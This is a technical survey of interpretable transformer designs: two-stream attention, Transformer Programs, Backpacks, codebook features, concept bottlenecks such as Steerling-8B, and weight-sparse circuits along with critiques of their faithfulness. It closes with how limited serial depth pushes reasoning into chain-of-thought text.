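The design also limits how heads exchange information. With six heads and 516 dimensions, each head has 86 coordinates, and an ordinary matrix mixing all 516 has 266,256 weights. *Independent* mixing lets each head transform only its own coordinates, which takes 44,376 weights. *Kronecker* mixing, which Kerce and Fox recommend, lets each head add multiples of other heads' contents without rearranging their coordinates. It takes just 36 weights, which an analyst can print as a six-by-six table. Kronecker mixing can't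 mix coordinates within a head, so independent mixing isn't a special case of it, although Kerce and Fox present it as one.

They tested the design on models with up to 29 million parameters, trained on grade-school teaching materials.

| Mixing in attention | Mixing in MLPs | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 2.42 | |
| Kronecker | Ordinary | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Ordinary | 2.50 | 3.3% |
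| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

An increase of 0.20 nats, as in the last row, means that the model gives the correct token about 18% less probability on average. These figures leave out the increase in loss from splitting the stream, because the model in the first row already has two streams. In a separate experiment with Kronecker mixing, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or about 3.5%. If the two increases add up, the loss rises by about 6% in total for the recommended design and about 11% for the fully independent one. These totals are rough, because the experiments used different vocabularies and lengths of training.

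The evidence for readability is indirect. When Kerce and Fox deleted the token stream from a trained model, the loss rose by 36%, and when they deleted the context stream it rose by 9.5%, so the streams carry different information. Independent mixing also made the heads more specialized, and a function concentrated in one head is easier to study than one spread across many. One head identified the word that a pronoun refers to in 48% of cases, while in the ordinary version several heads each did so in 25% to 30%.

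Another test sharpened attention until each head attended almost entirely to one token. Kerce and Fox argue that a network that still works after this change has learned discrete steps, which should be easier to describe than a blend of many tokens. All the models still worked, but the loss rose by 16% with Kronecker mixing, 20% with ordinary, unrestricted mixing and 27% with independent mixing. The test therefore provides little evidence in favour of the constraints, since the unrestricted model also passed and did better than the one with independent heads.

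A stricter version of the design freezes the token stream at the original word embeddings, so everything a head copies, in any layer, is a transformed word. An output-value table therefore describes well what a head copies in every layer, although it describes a head's direct effect exactly only in the simplest one-layer transformers. The frozen version did no worse than the other two-stream version (2.66 against 2.67). But attention then has to write to the context stream along with the MLPs, so the two no longer write to separate streams. Which positions a head attends to also still depends on everything computed so far.

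### A network that turns into code

In 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen introduced *Transformer Programs*, networks that can be turned into readable programs. The residual stream is a set of separate variables, each with its own coordinates and a limited number of possible values. A head reads particular variables, attends to exactly one position, and writes the result to a new variable that no other component can overwrite. Each MLP reads so few variables that one can list its output for every combination of their values.

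Gradient descent can't choose directly among discrete options, so training uses a smoothed version in which the network samples its choices from probabilities that gradually become more decisive. The researchers then fix the most likely choices and print the result as a Python program. To reverse a list of four items, for example, a head could follow the rule that position 0 copies from position 3, position 1 from position 2, and so on. The program does exactly what the network does, so it is a faithful explanation of the network.

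The code can still be hard to follow. If an MLP reads two variables with 64 possible values each, its table has 4,096 rows. Someone can look up any row without seeing why the table has those entries, or whether they follow a rule. Code guarantees that a description exists, but people get the kind of understanding they want only if the program is short and its variables are recognizable.

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on small algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, and on simple language tasks, such as finding names in a sentence. Kerce and Fox consider it an open question whether such discrete algorithms extend to ordinary language modelling. The method's constraints are much tighter than those of the Dual-Stream Transformer. A language model has to keep track of many uncertain possibilities at once, which is awkward when each variable holds only one value.

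### Word senses, codes and small experts

Other designs leave most of the computation alone and restrict the units in which the network expresses its results. In a *Backpack* model, introduced by Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues in 2023, every word in the vocabulary has a fixed set of sense vectors. To predict the next word, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far:

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\sum_{\ell}\alpha_{ij\ell}\,c_\ell(t_j)$$

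Here $c_\ell(t_j)$ is sense $\ell$ of the word at position $j$, and $\alpha_{ij\ell}$ is a nonnegative weight. The unembedding turns $o_i$ directly into scores. A sense that raises the score of "her" therefore does so in every text, and the context can only change how strongly, which makes edits predictable. The researchers traced part of the model's gender bias about professions to one sense and reduced it by scaling that sense down in every context.

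The weights $\alpha$, however, come from an ordinary transformer. When the model chooses between two continuations of a long argument, the sense vectors show which words' senses favoured each continuation, but the computation that set their weights is as hard to read as in any other transformer. The Backpack also needed 170 million parameters to match the loss of a GPT-2 model with 124 million.

In the same year, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman proposed *codebook features*, which restrict activations throughout the network. At each chosen place, the method compares the activation vector with a learned list of vectors, called codes, and replaces it with the sum of the few closest ones. An analyst can then describe each state by listing its active codes. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the codebook is part of the model, so there is no unexplained remainder. The researchers trained such models with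 up to 410 million parameters and reported only a modest loss of performance.

A network can work with surprisingly few codes, but choosing 8 codes from 1,000 still allows about $2\times10^{19}$ combinations. The design doesn't prevent two codes from meaning something different together than they do apart, so an analyst may need to learn more than the 1,000 individual meanings.

Some architectures use many small experts so that each can, in principle, specialize in something narrow. *Monet*, from 2024, has 262,144 experts in each layer. Storing them all separately would take far too much memory, so the model assembles each expert from two halves, drawn from two sets of 512. To test whether the experts had specialized, its designers switched off those associated with one field or one programming language. This mostly hurt performance in that area and left the rest largely intact. The largest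 Monet model had about 4 billion parameters.

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) uses larger experts but encourages only a few neurons in them to be active, partly through a router that favors experts with sparse activations. It reports better perplexity than GPT-2 and more interpretable units than a sparse autoencoder finds. Both designs guarantee only that few experts are active. The experts' recognizable jobs result from training, and part of their apparent selectivity may come from how the router sorts tokens, as in ordinary expert models. Experts built from shared halves raise a further doubt, since changing one half changes 512 experts at once.

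### A layer of named concepts

None of these units has a name until someone works out what it means. In a *concept bottleneck*, people choose the concepts first, and training teaches the network to use them. The largest language model of this kind is probably Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs, the company that built it, described it in *Steerling-8B* (2026) as the first model that can trace any token to its context, to concepts people understand, and to its training data.

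Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how it works. A pipeline of language models labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with more than 33,000 concepts. The network has an ordinary stack of transformer blocks, and just before the unembedding it splits the final state $h$ into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad \hat k=\sum_i k_iK_i,\qquad \hat u=\sum_j u_jU_j$$

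Each named concept has a vector $K_i$ and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1, which a small network calculates from $h$. A much larger set of unnamed concepts, with vectors $U_j$, works the same way. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is the part of $h$ that neither set captures. Because the unembedding is linear, every token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts.

Suppose the state is $(3,2)$, and the score of "Paris" is the sum of the two coordinates.

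| Part | Vector | Contribution to "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| France, with activation 0.9 and vector (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 1.8 |
| Tourism, with activation 0.2 and vector (0, 1) | (0, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| Unnamed concepts | (0.5, 1.0) | 1.5 |
| Remainder | (0.7, 0.8) | 1.5 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 5 |

If someone sets the activation of France to zero and leaves the other parts alone, the score drops by exactly 1.8, as the explanation predicts. In an ordinary model, direct logit attribution often fails to predict the effect of such an edit exactly.

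The equation doesn't force predictions to go through the concepts, although Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* says that the design "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The remainder is defined as the difference between $h$ and the concepts, so the three parts always add up to $h$. If every concept had an activation of zero, the remainder would be $(3,2)$ and "Paris" would still score 5. Unless someone edits a concept, the finished model gives the same output as it would without the concept layer.

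How much the concepts contribute to the prediction therefore depends on training. Madsen and colleagues randomly drop parts of the remainder during training so the network can't rely on it, and they add penalties that train the concepts to match their labels and account for more of $h$. They acknowledge that without these measures, the split could be exact while the concepts contribute almost nothing. They found that in larger models, more of the prediction comes from the concepts and less from the remainder. This is encouraging, but a small remainder isn't enough to make an explanation readable, because unnamed concepts far outnumber named ones.

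The names need checking too. In one experiment, people saw the words most characteristic of a concept and rated possible names for it from 1 to 5. The pipeline's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72. This shows that the concepts make sense to people, but not that the model's France concept means France, because the experiment tested the labels on the text and not the trained model. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a sports concept that also carries information about gender, so its name would be misleading even though its numbers would be right.

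The labels are also coarse. Each covers a passage of about 150 tokens or more, and training asks only that the concept appear somewhere in it. The penalty uses the probability that at least one token activates the concept:

$$k^{\text{passage}}=1-\prod_t(1-k_t)$$

One token with an activation of 0.9 gives 0.9, and ten tokens with an activation of 0.2 each give 0.89. The two patterns fit the label almost equally well, although they give very different explanations of individual tokens.

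Changing a concept's activation changes the scores by a known amount, so the concepts do have a causal effect on the model's output. A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* is therefore too strong in objecting that training a model to match an interpretability measure could make it look readable when the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The objection applies better to the computation of $h$, which happens before the concept layer. The concept layer has about 4% of the model's parameters, and nearly all the rest are used to compute $h$. The layer's output can show that the France concept added 1.8 to the score of "Paris", but not how the model computed that the text was about France. Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

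Steerling-8B also makes it easier to measure how much a word mattered, by masking the word and seeing how far the score falls. The model is trained to fill in masked tokens, so text with a masked word resembles its training data. An ordinary GPT model never sees masked tokens during training, so a change in its score may reflect the unfamiliar input more than the loss of the word.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of compute. The layer made the models slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale. They also report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also differ in data and training method, so the comparison with and without the layer is better evidence of the layer's effect on performance.

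### Where the complexity goes

One general reason to doubt all these designs is that two models that predict text equally well compute nearly the same function, so both must contain whatever complexity that function requires. If part of one model looks simpler, another part may be doing more of the computation.

The argument is not decisive, because ordinary networks are more complex than their tasks require. Turner and colleagues deleted most of the virtual weights in a one-layer transformer with little effect on its loss. A constraint could remove such unnecessary complexity without moving it elsewhere. To find out whether it does, researchers have to examine the parts that each design leaves unconstrained.

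| Design | What holds for any weights | What the design leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| SoLU | Strong inputs suppress weak ones | Spread features, which normalization restores |
| Bilinear MLP | An exact formula for each layer | The meaning of the inputs, and how layers combine |
| Dual-Stream Transformer | A record of which kind of block wrote what | Where heads attend, and what MLPs compute |
| Transformer Program | A complete program | The program's length and the logic of its tables |
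| Backpack | A fixed effect for each word sense | The transformer that weights the senses |
| Codebook | A short list of codes for each state | What the codes mean, alone and together |
| Many small experts | Few active experts | What each expert does |
| Concept layer | An exact split of every score | Everything before the last step |

SoLU is the clearest case of displacement. The constraint greatly reduced performance until normalization gave the network a way around it, and performance then recovered almost fully. Elhage and colleagues take this as circumstantial evidence that the suppressed features were useful. However, they had originally added the normalization to make training easier, which may explain some of the recovery.

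The Backpack and the concept layer are designed to make only the final step readable, leaving the earlier ones to an unrestricted transformer. This is enough for some purposes, such as removing an unwanted topic from a model's output, but not for predicting what the model will do with an unfamiliar input, because the unreadable earlier steps determine which senses or concepts become active.

Bilinear MLPs are the best evidence that an architectural constraint can make a network easier to interpret without hiding any of its computation, at least within a layer. The formula for a bilinear layer includes every term, and it led to the right answer in the image puzzle. In deeper models, the difficulty lies in analyzing the connections between layers and choosing features. That difficulty is at least visible, whereas an analyst who looked only at SoLU activations could believe the network was simpler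 than it was.

A small loss in performance may therefore mean either that the network had complexity to spare or that training found a way around the constraint. The way researchers choose designs makes the second possibility more worrying. They tend to keep those that score well on both performance and readability, and a design whose complexity the readability test misses will score well on both.

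Two better tests would make this harder. One is to delete the part that the constraint doesn't cover and measure how much worse the model performs. For a concept layer, this means removing the remainder and the unnamed concepts, then measuring how well the model predicts text from the named concepts alone. The other is to have people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, and to compare their accuracy with that for an ordinary model of equal loss. In the human tests of SoLU and Steerling-8B, people had the easier task of finding a theme for a neuron's strongest activations or a suitable name for a group of words.

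## Training with most weights set to zero

In an ordinary transformer, every MLP neuron reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream, so an analyst has thousands of weights to consider for each neuron. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed most of these connections from small transformers during training, leaving as few as one weight in a thousand nonzero.

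### Why spreading a feature becomes expensive

Suppose one neuron writes a feature to the residual stream and three later neurons read it. If the feature occupies a single coordinate, or *channel*, this takes four connections. If it is spread over four channels, each neuron needs four connections, for a total of 16. In general, $m$ writers and $n$ readers need $c(m+n)$ connections for a feature that occupies $c$ channels.

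A dense network has all of those connections anyway, so it can spread the feature without adding any. A network with a fixed number of nonzero weights has to take the 12 extra connections from other computations. Training should then favour the single channel unless spreading the feature reduces the loss more than using those connections elsewhere would.

Weight sparsity also breaks the rotation symmetry of the residual stream, because a rotation makes zero weights nonzero. Rotating the row $(1,0)$ by 45 degrees gives about $(0.71,0.71)$, which uses two connections instead of one. We should therefore expect features to line up with individual channels. Gao and colleagues found some support for this, as the kurtosis of the residual stream rose when they made the weights sparser.

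If a network has too few neurons, unrelated features may still have to share them even when most weights are zero. Gao and colleagues therefore made their networks much wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant.

### Training and pruning

After each ordinary update by the optimizer AdamW, the training procedure keeps the $k$ largest weights in a matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero:

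$$W\;\leftarrow\;\mathrm{Top}_k\big(W+\Delta W\big)$$

If $k=2$ and the updated weights are 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05, training keeps the first two and sets the others to zero. The optimizer still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so one can become nonzero again if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest weight kept. Training starts with a dense network and usually lowers $k$ over the first half of the run.

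The network also keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at many points, and its attention heads are small, with 16 dimensions each. A single dense table adds a score for each possible next token given the current one. It serves the same purpose as the direct path in the one-layer expansion, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

The models learned from Python code written by other language models. To find out how a model does something, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. They then searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each task. The parts, or *nodes*, are individual neurons, attention channels, and places where a block reads from or writes to one residual channel. Each node $i$ has a switch $m_i$ that is either 1 or 0:

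$$x_i\;\to\;m_i\,x_i+(1-m_i)\,\bar x_i,\qquad \text{minimize}\quad \text{task loss}+\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

A switched-off node has its average value $\bar x_i$ on every input, so it can't carry information about the prompt. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each node kept. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the search uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. In most experiments the target was a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. A circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights, or *edges*, between the remaining nodes.

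### A circuit that closes strings

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. It has to keep track of which quotation mark opened the string in a line such as `print("circuit sparsity` and then select `")` or `')` to close it. Readers can follow every step using the labels in Gao and colleagues' diagram.

| Component | Reads from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Residual channel 207 | Token embedding | Marks an opening double quote |
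| Residual channel 205 | Token embedding | Marks an opening single quote |
| MLP neuron 863, layer 0 | Channel 207 | Detects double quotes |
| MLP neuron 2790, layer 0 | Channel 205 | Detects single quotes |
| Residual channel 985 | Both neurons | Positive for either kind of quote |
| Residual channel 460 | Both neurons | Positive for double, negative for single |
| Head 82, layer 10, key channel 1 | Channel 985 | Makes the head attend to the opening quote |
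| Head 82, layer 10, value channel 0 | Channel 460 | Copies the kind of quote |
| Residual channel 83 | Value channel 0 | Carries the answer to the output |

The head's query is nearly constant, so at the end of the string it attends to any token with a large key, which is the opening quote. It copies that token's value, and the sign of the value determines which closing quote gets the higher score. Replacing the query with a constant on all the training text raised the loss by only 0.000026 nats.

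Together, the two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. It might therefore be possible to find this circuit by following the weights, without first choosing a task.

A second circuit decides whether a Python list should end with `]` or `]]`. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and another compares the average with a threshold. This explanation predicts that the model will close a long nested list as if it were flat, because the average falls as the list grows. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues tested the unpruned model and found that it did fail on long nested lists. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an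 extra opening bracket in a comment above the list.

The explanation correctly predicted how the whole model would behave on inputs outside the task, which is good evidence for it. But the circuit is less self-contained than the one for quotation marks. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components left out of the simplified version have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task. They spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied by hand, which they chose because they looked simple.

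### Smaller circuits at a high price

The main comparison is between a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on the training text. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, averaged over the tasks. Deleting only the circuit's nodes badly hurt the sparse model's performance, so those nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

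Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. One reason is that a wider network has more possible places for its connections, so the choice of which weights are nonzero can store more information. Longer training improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

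Sparse models are hard to scale up because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while everything else on the chip performs about 60 trillion. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think even specialized chips couldn't close it, because they would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place.

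In their main scaling comparison, Gao and colleagues trained models with between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights, far fewer than the 124 million parameters of the smallest GPT-2. They say that going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable is an open challenge, and the abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* for the 2026 ICML conference repeats this. Compute is one obstacle. Another is that in circuits for harder tasks, several nodes already shared a concept and also did other jobs. A more capable model might also need circuits too large for anyone to read.

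The team doesn't expect to train leading models this way. Its aim, according to a forum post also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, is a fully interpretable model roughly as capable as GPT-3. Researchers could study that model to learn what to look for in others.

### Circuits the model may not use

All the comparisons of size depend on the pruning procedure finding what the model actually does. Drori (2026) tested this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, by training two-layer models on short stories and extracting circuits for three language tasks. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable, but four further tests suggested that they often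 misrepresented how the models worked.

- **A nonsense task.** Drori asked for circuits that continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when", and the same sentence about a man with "is". The model has no reason to do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did so with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about 10.
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last word to the name. In a pruned circuit for choosing the pronoun, the same head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because the value nodes it kept respond almost only to names.
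- **Nodes with new jobs.** One node responds positively to male names in the full model and negatively to female names in the pruned one. Another detects questions only after pruning.
- **Different behaviour on new inputs.** The fourth test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the pruning data the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could match the first name or choose the opposite of the second. For sentences with two men or two women, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must mostly use the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did well on the original task. Many of them gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the new sentences.

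A small example helps explain the nonsense result. Suppose one node adds 5 to the score of "when" and another subtracts 5. The two cancel in the full model, but removing the second node raises the score of "when" by 5. With thousands of nodes, a search can produce the desired answer by choosing which ones to remove. A commenter on Drori's post reported similar problems with another method and suggested a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which of the discarded nodes to switch off, so that the circuit has to work whatever the rest of the network does.

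The search can also exploit normalization, because shrinking the final state can increase the useful component's share of it even when that component gets smaller. If the final state has a component of 2 in the right direction and a total length of 20, the component's share after normalization is 0.1. If pruning reduces the component to 0.2 and the total length to 0.28, the share rises to 0.71. When Drori held the normalization divisors at their values from the full model, the circuits became much larger. In one model they also behaved more like the full model on new sentences, but in a smaller one they behaved less like it.

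The important difference between Drori's procedure and the original is that Drori's sets discarded nodes to zero instead of their average, because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later regretted the choice, and thinks that averages might give more faithful circuits but add about 100 nodes to the one for matching a pronoun to a name. A commenter who appears to belong to the original team replied that averages had generally given smaller circuits in their own experiments. The commenter called the evidence about nodes and attention "very crisp" and didn't dispute the main conclusion. The original paper also acknowledges that its circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant nodes with their values from other inputs.

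The critique weakens the evidence for the sixteenfold difference more than the evidence for the quotation mark and bracket circuits. Gao and colleagues checked those circuits by changing individual activations as well as pruning, and the bracket circuit predicted new errors in the full model. The sixteenfold figure depends on automatic pruning alone. If a search finds spurious circuits more easily in a wider network, some of the difference could come from width. In Drori's experiments, the dense model had 128 residual channels and the sparse ones had 1,024 to 4,096. Running the nonsense task on sparse and dense models of several widths would help settle this.

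Drori takes the results as evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training itself. A test of sparse training therefore needs to avoid pruning.

### One weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights in the MLPs without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on text like its training data, and recorded where the predictions changed most. They then gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters.

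To score a function $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ is true, and then everywhere except where it is false. Let $\Delta$ be the rise in loss from removing the weight everywhere, and let $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_{\neg f}$ be the rises in these two partial tests. The score is

$$\min\left(1-\frac{\Delta_f}{\Delta},\;\frac{\Delta_{\neg f}}{\Delta}\right)$$

For example, suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units, keeping it only where $f$ is true raises it by 1, and keeping it only elsewhere raises it by 8. Keeping the weight where $f$ is true prevents 0.9 of the rise, and keeping it only elsewhere leaves 0.8 of the rise, so the score is 0.8, the smaller of the two. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true for at most half of the text. The second condition excludes functions that are always true, which would score 1 without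 explaining anything.

The strictest version of the test scored each function again on ten new samples of text and counted only weights that passed reliably.

| Model | Training text | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | Short stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | Short stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | Varied text | 0.4% |

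Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. The sparse models did better even among weights with similar effects, so their advantage does not come only from having more weights with large effects. Those weights were the easiest to describe, and the dense models had few of them. Changing the language model that wrote the functions shifted the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change how the four models ranked.

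In the quotation-mark circuit, the connection from channel 207 to neuron 863 scored 0.99 on this test, and the one from channel 205 to neuron 2790 scored 0.98. The test used ordinary code, so these two connections have describable roles outside the artificial task. Another of neuron 863's connections scored zero.

Studying weights can also reveal distinctions that are not visible in a neuron's activations. For example, one neuron in the same model responds to numbers, and separate weights among its nine incoming ones matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

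Most nonzero weights had no reliable description, even in the best model. Some may have roles that a short function can't express, since the functions use only nearby tokens and can't refer to things like the subject of a sentence. The descriptions also specify only when a weight matters. An analyst who knows that a weight matters after the word "import" still doesn't know what the network computes there, or how thousands of such weights combine.

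### Factoring an existing model

Training a sparse model from scratch is expensive, and the result is a different model from the one people use. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead take a trained dense model and replace each weight matrix by the product of two sparse ones. Written for an input $h$,

$$Wh\;\approx\;\sum_i a_i\,\big(b_i^\top h\big)$$

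Each term is a new unit that reads the input through the sparse vector $b_i$ and writes its result along the sparse vector $a_i$. The procedure alternates between improving the $b_i$ and improving the $a_i$, while keeping the number of nonzero entries under a set limit. It measures the error on activations from real text, so that it doesn't waste connections on inputs the model never receives. A variant that uses only the weights works less well when the limit is low.

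Yan and colleagues first replaced a single MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small and in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. Training the replacement took less than 1% of the data that a transcoder needs to predict text equally well, and the resulting circuits had fewer connections.

They then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start. Each model had about 26.8 million nonzero weights in these layers.

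| Method | Text used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring alone | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| Factoring, then adjusting the nonzero values | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from scratch | 2.9 billion tokens | 3.45 |

The token counts leave out the original training of GPT-2, which the factoring methods depend on. This doesn't matter to an analyst who already has a dense model, but the table doesn't show which method would take less training from scratch. The circuits were similar in size on two of four tasks. On the other two, deleting the circuit from the model trained from scratch had almost no effect, so either the model didn't use the selected units or it hadn't learned those tasks well.

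This sparsity is also much milder than in Gao and colleagues' work. About a third of the weights in these layers remain, compared with one in a thousand in their sparsest models. The output matrix of a GPT-2 Small MLP has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs. If it is factored into about 770 units, as in one of the paper's experiments, and the budget is half the original number of weights, each unit has around 1,500 connections. That is fewer than the 3,840 each unit would have in a dense factorization, but still too many to draw on a whiteboard.

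At least some of the new units had recognizable roles. In a circuit for comparing numbers, four of the six units that Yan and colleagues examined responded to numbers, quantities or measurements in unrelated text.

### Prior or constraint

Strictly speaking, weight sparsity isn't part of the architecture. The same architecture could run with dense weights, and the step that sets small weights to zero is part of the optimizer. The extra width, the small heads and the limits on activations are architectural. The pattern of zeros could also become architectural if a new network were built and trained with only the remaining connections, but finding that pattern requires training a sparse model first.

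The budget is also stronger than an inductive prior, because it rules out solutions with too many nonzero weights even when they fit better. This explains why sparser models of the same size predict text less well. Other inductive priors determine which of the remaining solutions training finds, and longer training generally led to larger circuits under the same budget. Limiting the number of connections therefore doesn't guarantee that they form readable circuits.

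The comparison at equal loss doesn't isolate the effect of the zeros, because the sparse model has to be wider to match the dense one. Gao and colleagues' other experiments, which changed one setting at a time, are better evidence. With the total number of parameters fixed, circuits shrank as the number of nonzero weights fell. Limiting the activations improved the trade-off up to a point, then made it worse.

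Some of the team see training a new model as a drawback of the method, not its purpose. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that the real goal is to have few connections between features. Setting weights to zero is a simple way to ensure this, and it leaves no interference weights. Factoring a trained model serves the same goal but doesn't affect what the original model learned, so in that case sparsity is neither a prior nor a constraint on learning.

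### A different algorithm or a tidier layout

A sparse model might use the same algorithm as a dense one, with the parts arranged more neatly, or it might use a different algorithm. A circuit from a sparse model is a useful guide to dense models only if they share an algorithm. We can't tell from circuit size whether they do, because rotating a dense model's residual stream can change the number of connections without changing the algorithm.

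Comparing which components two models use is also difficult. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. On correctly solved proofs, the overlap in groups of connections between the dense model and one with 75% of its weights set to zero was 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely above a random baseline of 0.155.

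For the ten most important attention heads, the overlap between the two models was 0.666 when the procedure broke ties in numerical order, but only 0.028 when it broke them at random. Many heads had equal scores, so taking them in numerical order tended to choose the same ones in both models.

The low overlap doesn't show that the algorithms differ. Reordering the heads in a layer doesn't change the output, so two models could do exactly the same thing with head 3 in one and head 90 in the other. In an example that Sheng and Fu examined, attention in both models selected a few earlier tokens and copied information from them, and MLPs then raised the scores of the right words. Many different procedures would fit that description, so it doesn't establish that the models share an algorithm.

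Gao and colleagues' work provides better evidence that sparse and dense models share steps. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, as the bracket circuit predicts. Sparse and dense models also did poorly on the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models with different random seeds. But models can make the same mistakes for different reasons, and long lists may be difficult for several algorithms.

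Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate between their activations before each block. They changed a sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to translate the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. So a simple map can connect the two models' representations of quotation mark type. However, the training rewarded the sparse model for matching the dense one, so this result doesn't show what a sparse model would learn on its own.

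Modular addition would allow a more decisive test, because researchers can already distinguish several methods of solving it, such as Clock and Pizza. They could train dense and sparse networks of equal accuracy from many random seeds, varying only the number of nonzero weights, and count how often each method appears. A change in those proportions would mean that sparsity affects which algorithm a network learns, whereas smaller circuits with unchanged proportions would mean that the benefit comes from how the weights implement the same algorithms.

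## How limited depth pushes reasoning into written text

Sparse training and readable architectures aim to make the inside of a network easier to follow. An ordinary transformer can carry out only a fixed number of steps in a row before it produces a token, so a longer calculation has to continue outside the network, in the text the model writes. Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers call this text the *chain of thought*.

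### Counting the steps

*Serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. In a 60-layer transformer, each state at layer 30 depends on layer-29 states at the same and earlier positions, and so on down to the embeddings. A single prediction therefore depends on at most 60 layers in sequence. A longer prompt adds parallel computation but does not lengthen this chain.

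Suppose a text describes five cups in a row and then lists swaps between them. If a model works out the first swap in layer 1, it can work out the second only in layer 2 or later, the third only in layer 3 or later, and so on. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) describe this as a general problem in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*. Each new event pushes the model's record of the situation into deeper layers, where shallower layers can't use it, until no layers remain. At one swap per layer, a 60-layer model can follow 60 swaps.

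Writing out intermediate results gets around the depth limit. The model turns the output of layer 60 into a token, and the token's embedding enters the bottom of the stack at the next position. Through attention, layer 31 at a later position can read only the output of layer 30 at earlier positions, so a result from a late layer can return to an early one only through a written token. With 1,000 tokens of written reasoning, a chain of results can pass through up to 60,000 layers. In the cups example, the model could write down the new order after every swap.

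There is a faster method than one swap per layer, though. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so a model could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing 1,000 swaps in ten rounds. How much serial depth a task needs depends on the best parallel method for it, which is a question for complexity theory.

### What written steps add in theory

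*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how the number of written tokens affects what a transformer can compute. The table combines its results with earlier work on transformers that answer without writing intermediate tokens.

| Written tokens for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve |
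| About $\log n$ | Only problems that need memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| About $n$ | Among others, any problem that a finite automaton can solve, including the cups |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

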